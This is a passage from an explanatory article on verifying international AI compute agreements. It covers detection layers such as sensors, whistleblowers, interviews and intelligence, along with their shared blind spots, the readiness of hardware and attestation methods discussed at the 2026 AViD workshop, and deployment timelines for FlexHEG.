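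| Analog sensors | Power use that the declared jobs don't explain, with reruns of samples | Enclosures that lock servers unless they comply | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Reports from staff | Loyal accomplices |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Inconsistent accounts | Staff who lie well |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | The same | Evidence that third parties can hardly check |

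(The chip records and the locked enclosures could change places.)

Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent and write that each could verify compliance on its own if fully built. However, the layers share several weaknesses in detecting hidden sites. A lock protects only chips that have one, so somebody first has to find the chip factories and the older clusters by other means, as the paper acknowledges. Whistleblower programmes and interviews depend on the same employees, so a government that picks loyal staff and threatens the rest weakens both. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of finding a hidden data centre, all three would miss it 12.5% of the time. If two of them always failed together, the figure would be 25%.

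The layers are also meant to detect activity on the scale of thousands of high-end chips working for months, so they may miss smaller violations, such as running a finished model on a modest cluster. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) likewise notes that its approach could govern only the frontier of AI. Faster chips and more efficient algorithms will shrink the cluster needed for a given violation. Baker and colleagues therefore don't expect verification to keep a particular capability out of reach indefinitely. They see it as a way to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

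Arms control offers some encouragement, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, even though the information could have helped an attacker choose targets. A register of large data centres would require similar disclosure. Finding what a state has left off the register may be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a data centre doesn't need rare, detectable radioactive materials, and anyone can copy a model across a border.

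### How close the methods are to use

On 17 May 2026, the AI safety organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers at the AViD workshop. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, many of the approaches discussed were not yet ready to deploy at scale, though participants thought stronger assurance was becoming technically feasible. Proving which version of a model is running looked achievable with current methods and commercially useful. Confidential computing was still poorly suited to the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. One speaker presented a prototype that reproduces a model's outputs despite variation between GPU runs, and others had begun to measure whether a chip's power use reveals what kind of job it is running.

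The organisers also judged that attestation from inside a data centre under an adversary's control would probably not be enough on its own against a state. They expected outside measurements to resist some kinds of manipulation better. Power readings are coarse, so they are less precise evidence but also less likely to leak commercial secrets.

Hardware with built-in guarantees will take longer. Petrie and Aarne aim for large-scale deployment by 2027, so that FlexHEG could be part of the data centres planned for this decade. But they estimate that fully integrated versions would displace older chips in frontier development only 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. Even if one had started when they wrote in April 2025, the older chips would be displaced between the end of 2028 and early 2033. They therefore favour parts that operators can add to existing machines, in particular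 a replacement for the network card that connects an accelerator to the rest of the cluster.

AI developers have expressed some interest in the kind of agreement that would need such tools. *AViD Workshop 2026* quotes OpenAI's view that coordinating a slowdown at "critical junctures" could be beneficial, and adds that leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind would prefer to slow down collectively. These statements fall far short of agreeing to let a rival government install taps in a data centre. Anthropic's commitment to build a prototype of provable inference is more concrete, but such proofs show only that a declared job ran as described. Two research groups at the workshop discussed proofs of how much computation a training run used, which would be closer to what a treaty needs.

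Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the on-chip and off-chip layers until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need much less preparation. If two governments signed an agreement soon, they would have to depend mainly on people to find hidden sites, but could start testing taps and proofs at declared sites.
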